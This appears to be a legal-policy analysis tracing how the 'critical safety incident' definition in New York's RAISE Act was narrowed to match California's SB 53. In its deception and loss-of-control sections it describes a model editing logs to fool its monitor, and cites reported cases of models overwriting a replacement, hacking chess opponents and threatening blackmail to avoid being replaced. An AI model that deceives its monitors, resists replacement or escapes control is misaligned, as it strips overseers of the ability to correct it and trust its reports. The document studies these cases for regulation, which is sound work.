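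A comparison with earlier beliefs has its own drawback, because it favors pessimistic companies. A company that had always assumed that one dangerous request in a thousand would get past its filters could treat each request that did as confirming its estimate, while a more confident company would have had to report the first one.

The bill also sets no minimum increase in risk. Bores spoke of "a real risk", but the text requires only "an increased risk", and a small increase can matter a great deal when the disaster is this large. Labenz pointed out during the interview that a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people equals 100 expected deaths, which is the bill's threshold. No company can measure probabilities that small. Many developers would probably have used a simpler test, such as whether they would be embarrassed if the attorney general learned of the event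 from a newspaper.

### Objections to the definition

The industry's campaign against the bill was mostly about issues other than the incident definition, such as liability. The most pointed criticism of the definition came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had often called for AI regulation. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported in June 2025 that Clark had "some concerns", including that key definitions were too broad or unclear. In his own post, Clark singled out "safety incident" as "extremely broad/unclear" and objected to the 72-hour deadline. He predicted that companies would file many unnecessary reports, which would distract them from the big issues.

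Bores had already given his main reply to the worry about over-reporting when Labenz raised the coding assistants. He said that a minor event that does not increase the risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage is "not something to report". That reply settles trivial cases but is less helpful for doubtful ones, such as the borrowed password. In doubtful cases, developers had a reason to report, since wrongly staying silent risked a fine of millions of dollars and an unnecessary report took only a little time. Clark also complained that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Bores called that scaremongering, because courts typically keep the maximum for severe violations. Even so, a cautious company lawyer would probably have reported most doubtful cases, so Clark was likely right that there would be extra reports.

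The reports are much less likely to have distracted anyone at the company. A report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. thezvi drafted a two-sentence example, which gave the date someone had gained access to a frontier model and said the company was now more worried about future unauthorized access. A real report would have needed slightly more than that. The example gives a reason to fear another break-in, but the definition requires evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, so the developer would have had to explain what an intruder could do with the model, which might take a paragraph. Any serious burden would have fallen on the state offices that had to read the reports and pick out the important ones.

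The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, listed critical harm among the bill's "vague concepts". In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) defended other criticized words in the bill, such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable", but the argument also applies to critical harm. Salib argued that all laws contain some open-ended terms, and that flexible standards have advantages in a field where nobody yet knows which precautions work best. Bores made a similar case on the podcast, saying that people want a law to specify exactly what they must do, but also want it to keep up with technology that will look different in six months. By Bores's count, about as many commenters had asked for more detail as for less.

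This is a good defense of a duty to act reasonably, because courts can work out over the years what that duty means, but it is a weaker defense of a duty to report. A developer has to classify a strange event within days, without any court decisions to consult. The June 2025 text also did not give any agency the power to clarify the definition with rules or examples. A list of a dozen sample incidents, like the ones Labenz and Bores talked through in a few minutes, would have answered much of the criticism without changing the definition.

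On the deadline, Bores replied to Clark that New York's financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that only a short initial report was due. thezvi also compared the rule to reporting cybersecurity breaches, and added that waiting longer could often have serious consequences. The comparison is fair for a theft of weights, which is itself a cybersecurity breach, but less so for a model's behavior. A bank can often establish within three days that an intruder got in, but it may take weeks of experiments to work out whether an agent's odd action was a fluke or a sign of something dangerous.

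The definition would have eased that problem, though neither side seems to have pointed this out. The 72 hours began only once the developer had good reason to believe that a safety incident had occurred, and a listed event did not count as one until there was evidence of increased risk. A company still running experiments could have argued that the 72 hours had not begun. This would have given honest developers time to assess an event, but it would also have let a dishonest developer delay reporting indefinitely by continuing to experiment.

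## June 2025 to March 2026: how the definition was replaced

New York replaced its definition with wording from SB 53, a bill California legislators were still rewriting when the RAISE Act passed in June 2025. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. Shortly before the final votes, California limited this requirement to thefts that caused injury, and New York copied that wording.

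### California adds an injury requirement

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 twice that summer, which makes the change easy to trace. The first analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on July 16, describes the bill as amended on July 8. The second, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on September 11, describes it as amended on September 5. Both versions of the bill list four kinds of "critical safety incident".

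| | July 8 version | September 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight compromise | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights | Same, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Same, with a changed definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Causing "death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property" | Causing "death or bodily injury" |
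| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Same, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

In the September analysis, staff wrote that the amendments had cut certain categories back to "those that actually result in harm". They listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Strictly, that describes only the change to weight compromise. Deception required no harm in either version. Loss of control already required harm in July, and the amendment only removed property damage from the kinds of harm that counted. If a model escaped its developer's control and emptied bank accounts without hurting anyone, the July version would have covered it. The September version would not, unless the losses were large enough to count as a catastrophe.

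The July clause on weights was flawed because, read literally, it covered an engineer who only opened a file of weights without the right permission. New York's evidence-of-risk test would have excluded that, so in July California had the stricter rule on theft. California's drafters could have fixed the flaw with a similar test, as they did for deception in the same round of amendments. Instead, they required an injury for weights, and the analysis does not explain why.

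The September version widened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, but narrowed it in two other ways. The harm had to come from a single incident, where the July version had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". Cyberattacks counted only if a model made them with no meaningful human oversight, while the July version had included models that helped someone carry one out.

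Nobody has said publicly who proposed the injury requirement. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, a committee that deliberates in secret weakened California's bill on August 29, and dozens more edits followed by September 5. Erik Mebust, communications director for the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff could not explain individual edits. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported in a second article that legislative officials later declined to release documents about contacts with industry. California's open-records law for the Legislature shields lawmakers' correspondence.

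The committee's analysis also quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The groups welcomed the recent amendments but objected to the fines, the 15-day reporting deadline and the bill's treatment of models that other companies had modified. In the quoted passages, they don't object to the incident categories, which were narrower by then.

Parts of the September analysis did not match the amended bill. Staff still described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms and deal with them "before escalating into catastrophes". They also wrote that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define" critical incidents, although by then a theft that hurt nobody could be reportable under one bill and not the other. The amendments had been published only late the previous week, so staff were probably rushed. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on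 September 29.

### Lobbying over the RAISE Act

Governor Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act, and both sides spent the autumn trying to influence her. The American Innovators Network, an industry campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the Act would destroy jobs. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, ran advertisements against Alex Bores, who was by then a candidate for Congress.

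Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, raised money with help from both supporters and opponents of the bill. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her on October 3 that brought in nearly $250,000. She also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC. A spokesperson for Hochul told Transformer that donations "have no impact on government decisions". The San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received favored the bill, and cited polls showing 84 percent support among New Yorkers.

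The industry's main request was that New York adopt California's law, SB 53. In City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), Samuels argued that if the two states had similar rules, "we've just created a national standard". Anthropic's Jack Clark had singled out the incident definition in June, but the accounts of this campaign do not mention anyone doing so during it. Lobbyists had little need to, since adopting SB 53 would mean adopting its definition too. It is therefore unclear how much the companies cared about this clause.

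### The governor's rewrite

On December 9 Hochul sent legislators a marked-up copy of the bill that replaced the whole text with SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The draft also adopted California's 15-day deadline and its maximum fine of $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of the draft, reported that it would remove key provisions the industry had opposed.

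Reporters noticed the change to incident reporting within days. Lapowsky wrote in Transformer that the old test was "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, while the new language required disclosure only after harm had occurred. City & State drew the same contrast, and a person familiar with the talks told Axios that the draft had dropped a requirement to report security incidents. These descriptions slightly overstated the change, because SB 53's deception category does not require harm, but they were right that the theft of model weights would have to be reported only if it led to harm. Given this coverage, legislators are unlikely to have overlooked the new definition when they accepted the deal ten days later.

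City & State's sources described the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and thought a veto likely if Hochul would not compromise. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing the rewrite, because the large developers already had to follow the same rules in California. That argument is strong for incident reports, because if both states list the same events, companies would not have to report any new kind of event under New York's list. New York would still get its own copy of each report, and its attorney general could fine a company that failed to send one.

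Two days after Hochul sent her draft, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones within 90 days. Alston & Bird explained that states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) suggested that federal lawyers might challenge the Act's disclosure duties as "compelled speech".

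Trump's order is a weak explanation for the new definition. Hochul's draft came before the order, although Trump had announced that week that he would sign one. A narrower definition would also have been a weak defense against the free-speech argument, because the law would still compel some reports. Matching California better addressed the order's other objection, that companies might face 50 conflicting sets of state rules. But none of the accounts of the talks gives this as Hochul's reason for choosing the definition.

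### What legislators won back

Hochul and the legislative leaders reached an agreement in time for her to sign the June 2025 text on December 19. They kept SB 53 as the base, and legislators obtained several changes, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and the sponsors' press release describe:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, where Hochul had proposed 15 days.
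- The duty would begin once a developer reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, even if it was not certain.
- Safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks, where California asks how it "approaches" them.
- A new state office would oversee the law and could make rules.
- The maximum fine for repeat violations would be $3 million. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

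The first two changes concern incident reports, but neither affects which events count as incidents. If a developer is almost sure that thieves have copied its weights, the reasonable-belief rule means it can't wait for proof before reporting. But under the weight clause, the theft is reportable only if the developer also reasonably believes that someone has died or been hurt as a result. The sponsors' press release obscured this by promising reports whenever developers "reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred", which used the old term for a duty that would now depend on the new definition.

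It is uncertain whether legislators fought for the old definition in particular. Route Fifty names two important provisions they failed to save, the coverage test based on computing costs and the ban on releasing unsafe models, but does not mention the definition. The best evidence that they tried to keep it comes from Gounardes, who told the San Francisco Public Press in January that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Gounardes said the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view on that" but might come back to fix it. The article discusses the injury requirement at length, but "that" could refer to California's approach in general.

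Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, defended the old clause on stolen weights. He said the sponsors had seen such a theft as "enough of a red flag" to make it reportable. This shows that they valued the clause, but not that they negotiated for it separately, for example by offering to give up other listed events to keep it. The talks were private, so there may be no record of such an offer. It is also unclear whether Hochul's office resisted harder on the definition than on the deadline, or whether legislators pushed less on the definition.

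The same article wrongly presents the New York wording as Gounardes's response to a flaw in California's. New York passed its bill in June, before California added an injury requirement to its weight clause later that summer. The article also calls the New York duty unconditional, but a theft triggered the duty only if it met the evidence-of-risk test.

### The reasons for the change and the objections to it

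In her approval memo, Hochul described the changes as "certain clarifications" to a bill that lacked specificity. The injury requirement is more specific than the evidence-of-risk test, and it addresses the complaint that developers could not tell what to report. But it does more than clarify, because it also excludes incidents that the original definition clearly covered, such as the theft of a model that gives expert help with nerve agents.

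The memo also promised that developers whose models other people had modified could "describe limitations" on what they knew in their incident reports, according to the passage that Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced. This partly met the objection that the trade associations had raised in California. The amendment, S8828, has no such clause (New York State Senate, 2026), but the omission makes little difference because developers can still state in a report what they do not know.

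Hochul's other reason was uniformity. Andrews quotes her in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* as saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step away from patchwork policy. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, indicating that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued that harmonization had spared developers much of the extra compliance work that opponents of state AI laws had predicted.

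The argument for a common standard is reasonable, because with two definitions a company would have to test each event against both and might have to explain why it had told one state and not the other. Yet legislators broke that uniformity when they won back the 72-hour deadline, and a company that operates in both states now has to meet New York's deadline. The wish for a common standard explains why Hochul started from SB 53, but it does not explain why she could give way on the deadline and not on the definition.

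Critics thought the change defeated the purpose of reporting. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that California's edit had turned an "early warning system into an exercise in post-disaster documentation", and that New York had made the same change by copying 12 lines. Dayen, executive editor of the liberal magazine The American Prospect, described Hochul's draft as language favored by the "Big Tech interests" that had recently held fundraisers for her. The timing of the donations supports the suspicion that donors influenced her but does not prove it, particularly since the bill's supporters had also raised a large sum for her. According to Lapowsky's sources, her draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked. They said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, but did not say which language.

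The sponsors publicly treated the deal as a victory. Bores told Route Fifty that they had "moved it beyond SB 53" and shown that California's law was only a first step. Gounardes called New York's law the strongest in the country. A few weeks later, he told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the result but did not consider the conversation over.

### A9449 and S8828

Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly as A9449 on January 6, 2026, and the Senate printed Gounardes's identical bill, S8828, on January 8. That day, Newsom said in his State of the State address that New York had "adopted our approach".

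S8828 passed the Senate Rules Committee 19 to 0 on January 20 and the full Senate 58 to 1 on January 28, according to PRIA's legislative tracking page, *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly's version, A9449, reached the Ways and Means Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *A 9449* (2026). Both houses have to pass the same bill, so the Assembly substituted S8828 for A9449 on February 25. It passed S8828 on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

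Legislators never amended S8828. Its number has no letter after it, unlike S6953-B, and the incident definition Hochul signed in March is the one printed in January. To restore the evidence-of-risk test, a senator would have had to reopen an agreement that the leaders of both houses had already made with the governor. Voting down S8828 would have kept the old definition, but it would also have broken the agreement under which Hochul signed the Act.

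### Was the old definition ever in force?

Under the June 2025 text published by the New York State Senate, the act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026. Governor Hochul did not sign the postponement until March 27.

The sponsors knew about the March 19 date. Before the votes, Richling told the San Francisco Public Press that if the Legislature had not finished by then, everyone involved would be "not doing our jobs correctly". The Legislature finished eight days early, but PRIA's timeline shows that the bill did not reach Hochul until March 20, so she could not have signed it in time.

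Neither the governor nor the attorney general seems to have commented on the gap, and law firms that gave March 19 as the effective date did so before the gap arose. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a policy tracker, records that the Act entered into force on March 19 with a grace period. However, it describes the duties in the amendment, which Hochul had not yet signed, and neither bill contains a grace period. The following is therefore an inference from the wording of the two bills.

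S8828 changed the Act's effective date to January 1, 2027, and that change took effect "immediately", meaning on March 27. Retroactive New York bills often provide that they "shall be deemed to have been in full force and effect" from an earlier date, but S8828 has no such provision. On the plainest reading, then, the June 2025 text was in force from March 19 until Hochul signed the postponement. A developer could reply that the Legislature clearly never meant the old text to apply, and that a court should treat the new date as if it had been there from the start, though this argument fits the amendment's purpose better than its wording.

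The gap could have mattered only to a developer that learned of a safety incident between March 19 and about March 24, because only that developer could have missed the 72-hour deadline while the duty to report still existed. A developer that learned of one on March 25 would still have had time to report when the postponement took effect. In any suit over a missed deadline, the attorney general would have had to rely on a definition that both houses had already voted to replace.

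## March 2026: the definition now in the law

The amendment that Hochul signed on March 27 put the current definition in section 1420(4) of New York's General Business Law. As the New York State Senate prints it, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- (a) Weight compromise: "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems.
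- (b) Catastrophe: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- (c) Loss of control: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- (d) Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The June 2025 text applied its evidence-of-risk test to every listed event. The enacted text replaces that general test with a separate condition in each clause, and the first three clauses require that harm has already happened.

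### Weight compromise

A court would probably accept a minor injury to one person as meeting the injury requirement, because the clause refers only to "bodily injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk a few lines earlier refers to "serious injury". Until someone is hurt, the clause does not cover the theft of any model, however dangerous the model is.

The clause also doesn't require the model to have contributed to the injury. Suppose a burglar steals a drive containing the model's weights from a data center and breaks a guard's wrist on the way out. Read literally, the clause covers this as unauthorized access that results in bodily injury, so the developer has to report it. If the burglar had copied the weights over the internet instead, the developer would not have to report it, although the danger to the public is the same. A developer could argue that the Legislature meant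 only injuries the model helped cause, but the text contains no such limit.

"Results in" is harder to apply when the injury comes later and through other people. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), in which a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Federal law lengthens a dealer's sentence if death "results from" the drug, and the Court held that this usually means the user would have lived without it. New York courts need not read a civil reporting law the same way. If they did, a developer would have to ask whether the victim would have been safe without the theft. If a gang used a stolen model to plan a poisoning but could have gotten the same advice from a model anyone can download, the developer could argue that the theft made no difference.

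The clause simplifies the June 2025 text by dropping its three conditions on harm done by other people, including the one about whether better security could have prevented the harm. A company can therefore no longer cite the quality of its defenses as a reason for not reporting a theft.

In practice, the developer may never learn of the injury. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes incidents, such as weight theft, in which the developer sees the triggering event but not the harm, which happens outside its own systems. If a stolen copy of a model in another country helps someone commit a murder, the police may discover the connection a year later or not at all. The Act comes closest to requiring a search for such connections when it requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

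The amendment also changed the list of acts. It added "modification", which covers an intruder who tampers with a model instead of copying it, for example by training it to obey a secret password. It removed malicious use, inadvertent release and escape. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would probably still count, because that is exfiltration. It is less clear whether an accidental release counts. If an engineer posts the weights on a public website by mistake, the posting may not be "unauthorized", because the engineer had permission to handle them, but the strangers who download the file may be getting unauthorized access. This clause doesn't cover malicious use of weights that the developer published deliberately, because the developer gave everyone access.

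### Catastrophic risk

Both the catastrophe clause and the deception clause depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injuries, or that property damage and losses will exceed $1 billion. The way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model must contribute materially to that harm. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

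- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Gluck calls expert-level assistance "a relatively high standard". A model that only helped a group order containers and rent a van would not meet it, even if the group's homemade nerve agent then killed 200 people.

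The list of crimes replaces the June 2025 text's general reference to New York's penal law and covers far fewer crimes. Suppose a model left in charge of a large battery site overrides the safety limits to earn more from selling electricity, causing a fire that destroys $2 billion of property but hurts no one. Recklessly damaging someone else's property is a crime in New York, so the June 2025 text could have covered the fire. That crime is not on the new list, so the fire now counts only if overriding the limits amounts to evading the user's control.

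The June 2025 text required that no human had meaningfully intervened. The enacted text also requires that there was no meaningful human oversight or supervision. If a technician watches an agent attack a hospital's computers and does nothing, nobody has intervened, but the developer could argue that the technician was overseeing the agent, and the state would answer that this oversight was not "meaningful".

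Evading control is the broadest of the three routes, and the June 2025 text had no equivalent. It requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If a model that runs a port's cranes gets around the shutdown command and 60 dockworkers are badly hurt, this route can apply even if a human who did the same thing would not have committed a crime.

#### What does not count

The Act excludes three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. It is less clear how similar the form has to be. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of SB 53, contrasts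 a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that can combine that information and guide the person through making one. On that view, working instructions compiled from 30 papers would not be in a form substantially similar to the papers themselves.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* warned that California's identical exclusion would leave employees unprotected if they raised concerns about federal agencies accidentally killing people with an out-of-control system. The exclusion has less effect on incident reports, because the weight and loss-of-control clauses do not use the term "catastrophic risk". If a federal agency lost control of a frontier model and one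 person died, the developer would still have to report it.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion adds nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Under a separate section of the amendment, in the New York State Senate copy, lost equity value does not count as damage to property. If a listed company spends $300 million repairing damage from a cyberattack and its shares lose $5 billion in value, the property damage is $300 million, well below the threshold.

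#### How much harm the catastrophe clause needs

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The natural reading is that such a risk materializes when harm on that scale happens, but the clause covers "harm" without giving a number. Suppose attackers use a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and release it in a crowded station, but the device partly fails and only three people need treatment. Because the attack took place, hurt people and could have caused mass death, a regulator could argue that the risk had materialized and that the three injuries were the resulting harm.

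The Act's rule on urgent incidents slightly supports this argument. It requires a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so the drafters expected some incidents to be reportable before the most serious harm had happened. But the rule would also make sense for a deceptive model that hasn't hurt anyone yet, or for an attack with 60 victims and more expected.

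The California committee's staff seem to have read the same words generously. Their example of a critical incident that needs an immediate call to the police was a developer's discovery that its model had "helped develop a bioweapon". That could happen without anyone being hurt, so the example goes beyond even the generous reading of the catastrophe clause, and it doesn't fit the other three clauses either. It is better evidence of what the staff expected the law to do than of what the law does. The higher threshold fits the word "materialization" better, but the lower one makes more sense for a reporting system. A careful developer would report the station attack without waiting to see whether it had more than 50 victims.

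The definition may have another gap because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. If a model caused a disaster of a kind nobody had imagined, its developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had existed and so none had materialized. The loss-of-control clause might still cover the disaster if it hurt anyone. The June 2025 text required foreseeability only when another person did the harm.

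### Loss of control

The Act does not define "loss of control" or specify who has to lose control, for how long, or whether the model has to resist. The California committee's analysis uses the phrase for very different events. In one passage, it means models that "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", which could describe almost any unsupervised agent that does damage. In another, the examples range from a program that scored points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing to a model that tried to avoid replacement. The boat-racing program maximized the score its designers gave it without escaping anyone's control.

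A New York court might look at this analysis, since New York copied the words, but the views of another state's committee staff would not carry much weight. The Act's own wording is more useful. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading" control, which is something the model does, while people can also lose control of a model because a stop button fails or a network goes down. Courts usually presume that lawmakers who use different words mean different things, so the loss-of-control clause probably covers some cases in which the model did not resist.

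At one extreme, a robot run by a frontier model keeps moving after its operator presses stop, and crushes someone's hand. That is plainly a loss of control. At the other, a patient becomes seriously ill because a nurse asked a model for a drug dose and got a wrong answer, which the nurse was free to check.

Agents will produce many cases between these. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cut its heating bill, and the agent also turns down the ventilation on a ward without permission. Two patients get worse. The staff could have stopped the agent if they had noticed. If losing control means that the model is acting outside anyone's direction, the staff lost it as soon as the agent changed the ventilation, but if it means being unable to stop the model, they never did. The broader meaning seems better, because people who don't know what an agent is doing aren't controlling it in any useful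 sense, but the developer could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

### Deception

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a clause like this one determines whether a developer must report an event that has not yet caused harm. This clause is the only part of the enacted text that covers risk, and it has several conditions.

Suppose a developer lets its model write code for internal systems and has a second program check a log of everything the model does. The model runs a forbidden command, then edits the log so that the second program finds only a harmless one. The model has deceived the developer to subvert its monitoring. If nobody was testing for this behavior, the developer only has to decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk to determine whether it is a safety incident.

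Small changes to the facts take the episode outside the clause:

- The model runs the forbidden command and leaves it in the log. It has broken a rule openly, without deceiving anyone.
- A customer runs the model with its own monitoring, and the model edits the customer's log. It has deceived a user, and the clause covers only deception of the developer.
- Engineers set up the whole situation to find out whether the model would edit the log. The clause excludes tests of this kind.

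The exclusion of customers' monitoring is odd, because the Act lists evading a user's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. As businesses give agents more work, much of the deception that matters could occur on customers' systems, where the developer's controls may not reach.

#### "Designed to elicit this behavior"

The exclusion for tests is clearly meant to avoid discouraging testing. Developers deliberately tempt their models to deceive during tests, and if each resulting deception counted as an incident, the companies that tested most would have the most incidents.

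It is unclear how closely an evaluation must match the behavior for the exclusion to apply. If a model fakes its results during an ordinary test of programming skill, the exclusion does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. A harder case is a safety test with 100 scenarios, only one of which gives the model a chance to mislead its developer. If "this behavior" means deception aimed at the developer's controls, only that scenario is exempt. If it means misbehavior in general, a company could exempt most of its safety testing by describing it as an attempt to elicit misbehavior. The narrower reading fits the grammar better. Deception during training is probably covered, because training is not ordinarily an evaluation.

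The California committee's examples show how much the clause leaves out. Its analysis lists several models that showed some ability to evade human oversight. GPT-4 told a worker it was trying to hire that it had poor eyesight, to get help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Another model inserted its code where its replacement was due to go, and others tried to win at chess by hacking their opponents. A version of Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The staff noted that all this happened in research settings. Probably none of it would be reportable, because GPT-4 deceived a worker, not its developer, and most of the other episodes came from experiments that researchers had set up to provoke such behavior.

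#### What remains of the risk test

Like the evidence-of-risk test, "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" does not specify a baseline for the increase, but it is stricter because the increase must be material. The Act already defines catastrophic risk as a "material" risk, so the developer has to find a material increase in a material risk.

Suppose the model edited the log only to hide that it had skipped a tedious check of its code. One company would see a shortcut and a clumsy cover-up, while another would reason that a model able to hide a small matter from its monitor could also hide a large one, and would report the incident. Jack Clark and other critics of the June 2025 text worried about such disagreements. The amendment confined them mostly to a single clause but did not resolve them.

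### Comparison with California's text

The definitions in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version that became law, match New York's word for word except in presentation. California numbers the four clauses instead of lettering them, writes "50" instead of "fifty", and gives the billion dollars in figures as well as words. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model, model weight and property also match, apart from cross-references.

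The same words can still have different effects in the two states, because neither Act specifies whose criminal law defines "assault". In New York, assault generally requires an injury, while in California an attempt to injure someone can be enough. This difference will rarely matter, because a catastrophic risk requires either mass injury or enormous property damage.

California also seems to have a second, wider definition in the part of SB 53 that protects employees who report dangers. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* quotes it as covering the weights of any foundation model and including thefts that result in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, and the RAISE Act has no such provision. *Designing escalation criteria* cites the wider definition as the test for reporting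 a theft, but California's reporting duty is in a separate chapter, whose definition requires death or bodily injury. A theft that only costs people money is not reportable in either state under the weight clause.

### The old and new definitions compared

| Event | June 2025 text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
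| Weight theft, nobody hurt | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| Weight theft that leads to an injury | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Reportable, however small the injury |
| Accidental release of weights | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Unclear, and only after an injury |
| Critical failure of controls | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Not reportable by itself |
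| Unauthorized use of a model | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Not reportable by itself |
| Model acts without being asked, nobody hurt | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Only if it deceives its developer and shows materially increased risk |
| Loss of control, one person hurt | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Reportable |

After weight theft, the rows on failed controls and unauthorized use lose the most coverage. For example, the June 2025 text clearly covered the pathogen filter that failed for two days while the model gave users detailed instructions. Under the enacted text, the developer need not report it, because nobody has been hurt, the weights are safe and the model hasn't deceived anyone. If the instructions later lead to an outbreak, the catastrophe clause may apply.

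The enacted text is broader in other ways. Under the model-weight and loss-of-control clauses, a single injury is enough, without proof that worse harm might follow. The threshold for mass harm is about half what it was. The definition now also covers "development" of a model, so a developer can no longer argue that harm done by a model still in training does not count.

### Three invented cases

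#### Weights stolen, nobody hurt

A criminal group copies the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into industrial control systems and offers the weights for sale online. The developer confirms within a day that the files are genuine.

Under the text that the New York State Senate published in June 2025, theft of weights is a listed event, and the sale is strong evidence that an attack has become more likely. The developer would have had to report the theft unless it was willing to rely on a strained argument about how foreseeable or preventable that attack was. Under the enacted text, it does not have to report anything yet, because no one has been injured. Even if the theft counts as a loss of control, that clause also requires an injury. If a buyer uses the model six months later to cause an explosion that injures a worker, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and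 the duty to report begins when the developer has good reason to connect the two. By then the state has lost six months in which it could have warned the operators of power stations and water works.

#### One person injured after a loss of control

A frontier model drives the forklifts in a warehouse. After an update, it stops responding to commands during turns, and a forklift that should have stopped breaks a worker's leg. The developer finds the fault that afternoon and fixes it.

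If a model driving a forklift keeps going for a few seconds after a stop command and hurts someone, the enacted text covers it, because the injury resulted from a loss of control of the model. The June 2025 text probably did not. Driving on after a stop command is a listed event because no user requested it, but a fault that affects forklifts while they turn is hardly evidence of a greater risk of 100 deaths. Both definitions would apply if the developer found that the model had learned to ignore any command that would make it miss a delivery target, and that chemical plants were using the same model. If the forklift's brakes had simply failed, neither definition would apply, because nobody would have lost control of the model.

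#### Sixty people seriously injured in an autonomous cyberattack

A trading firm leaves an agent running unsupervised overnight with instructions to make money on chemical prices. The agent attacks a factory's control system, causing a chlorine gas leak that seriously injures 60 people but does little property damage.

Suppose an AI model carries out a cyberattack that no user asked for, without meaningful human oversight, and seriously injures 60 people. This is a critical safety incident under the enacted text because the attack seriously injured more than 50 people in a single incident. Under the June 2025 text, 60 injuries fall short of critical harm, which requires at least 100. The developer would still have had to report the attack, because no user asked for it and it is strong evidence that another attack could injure 100 people.

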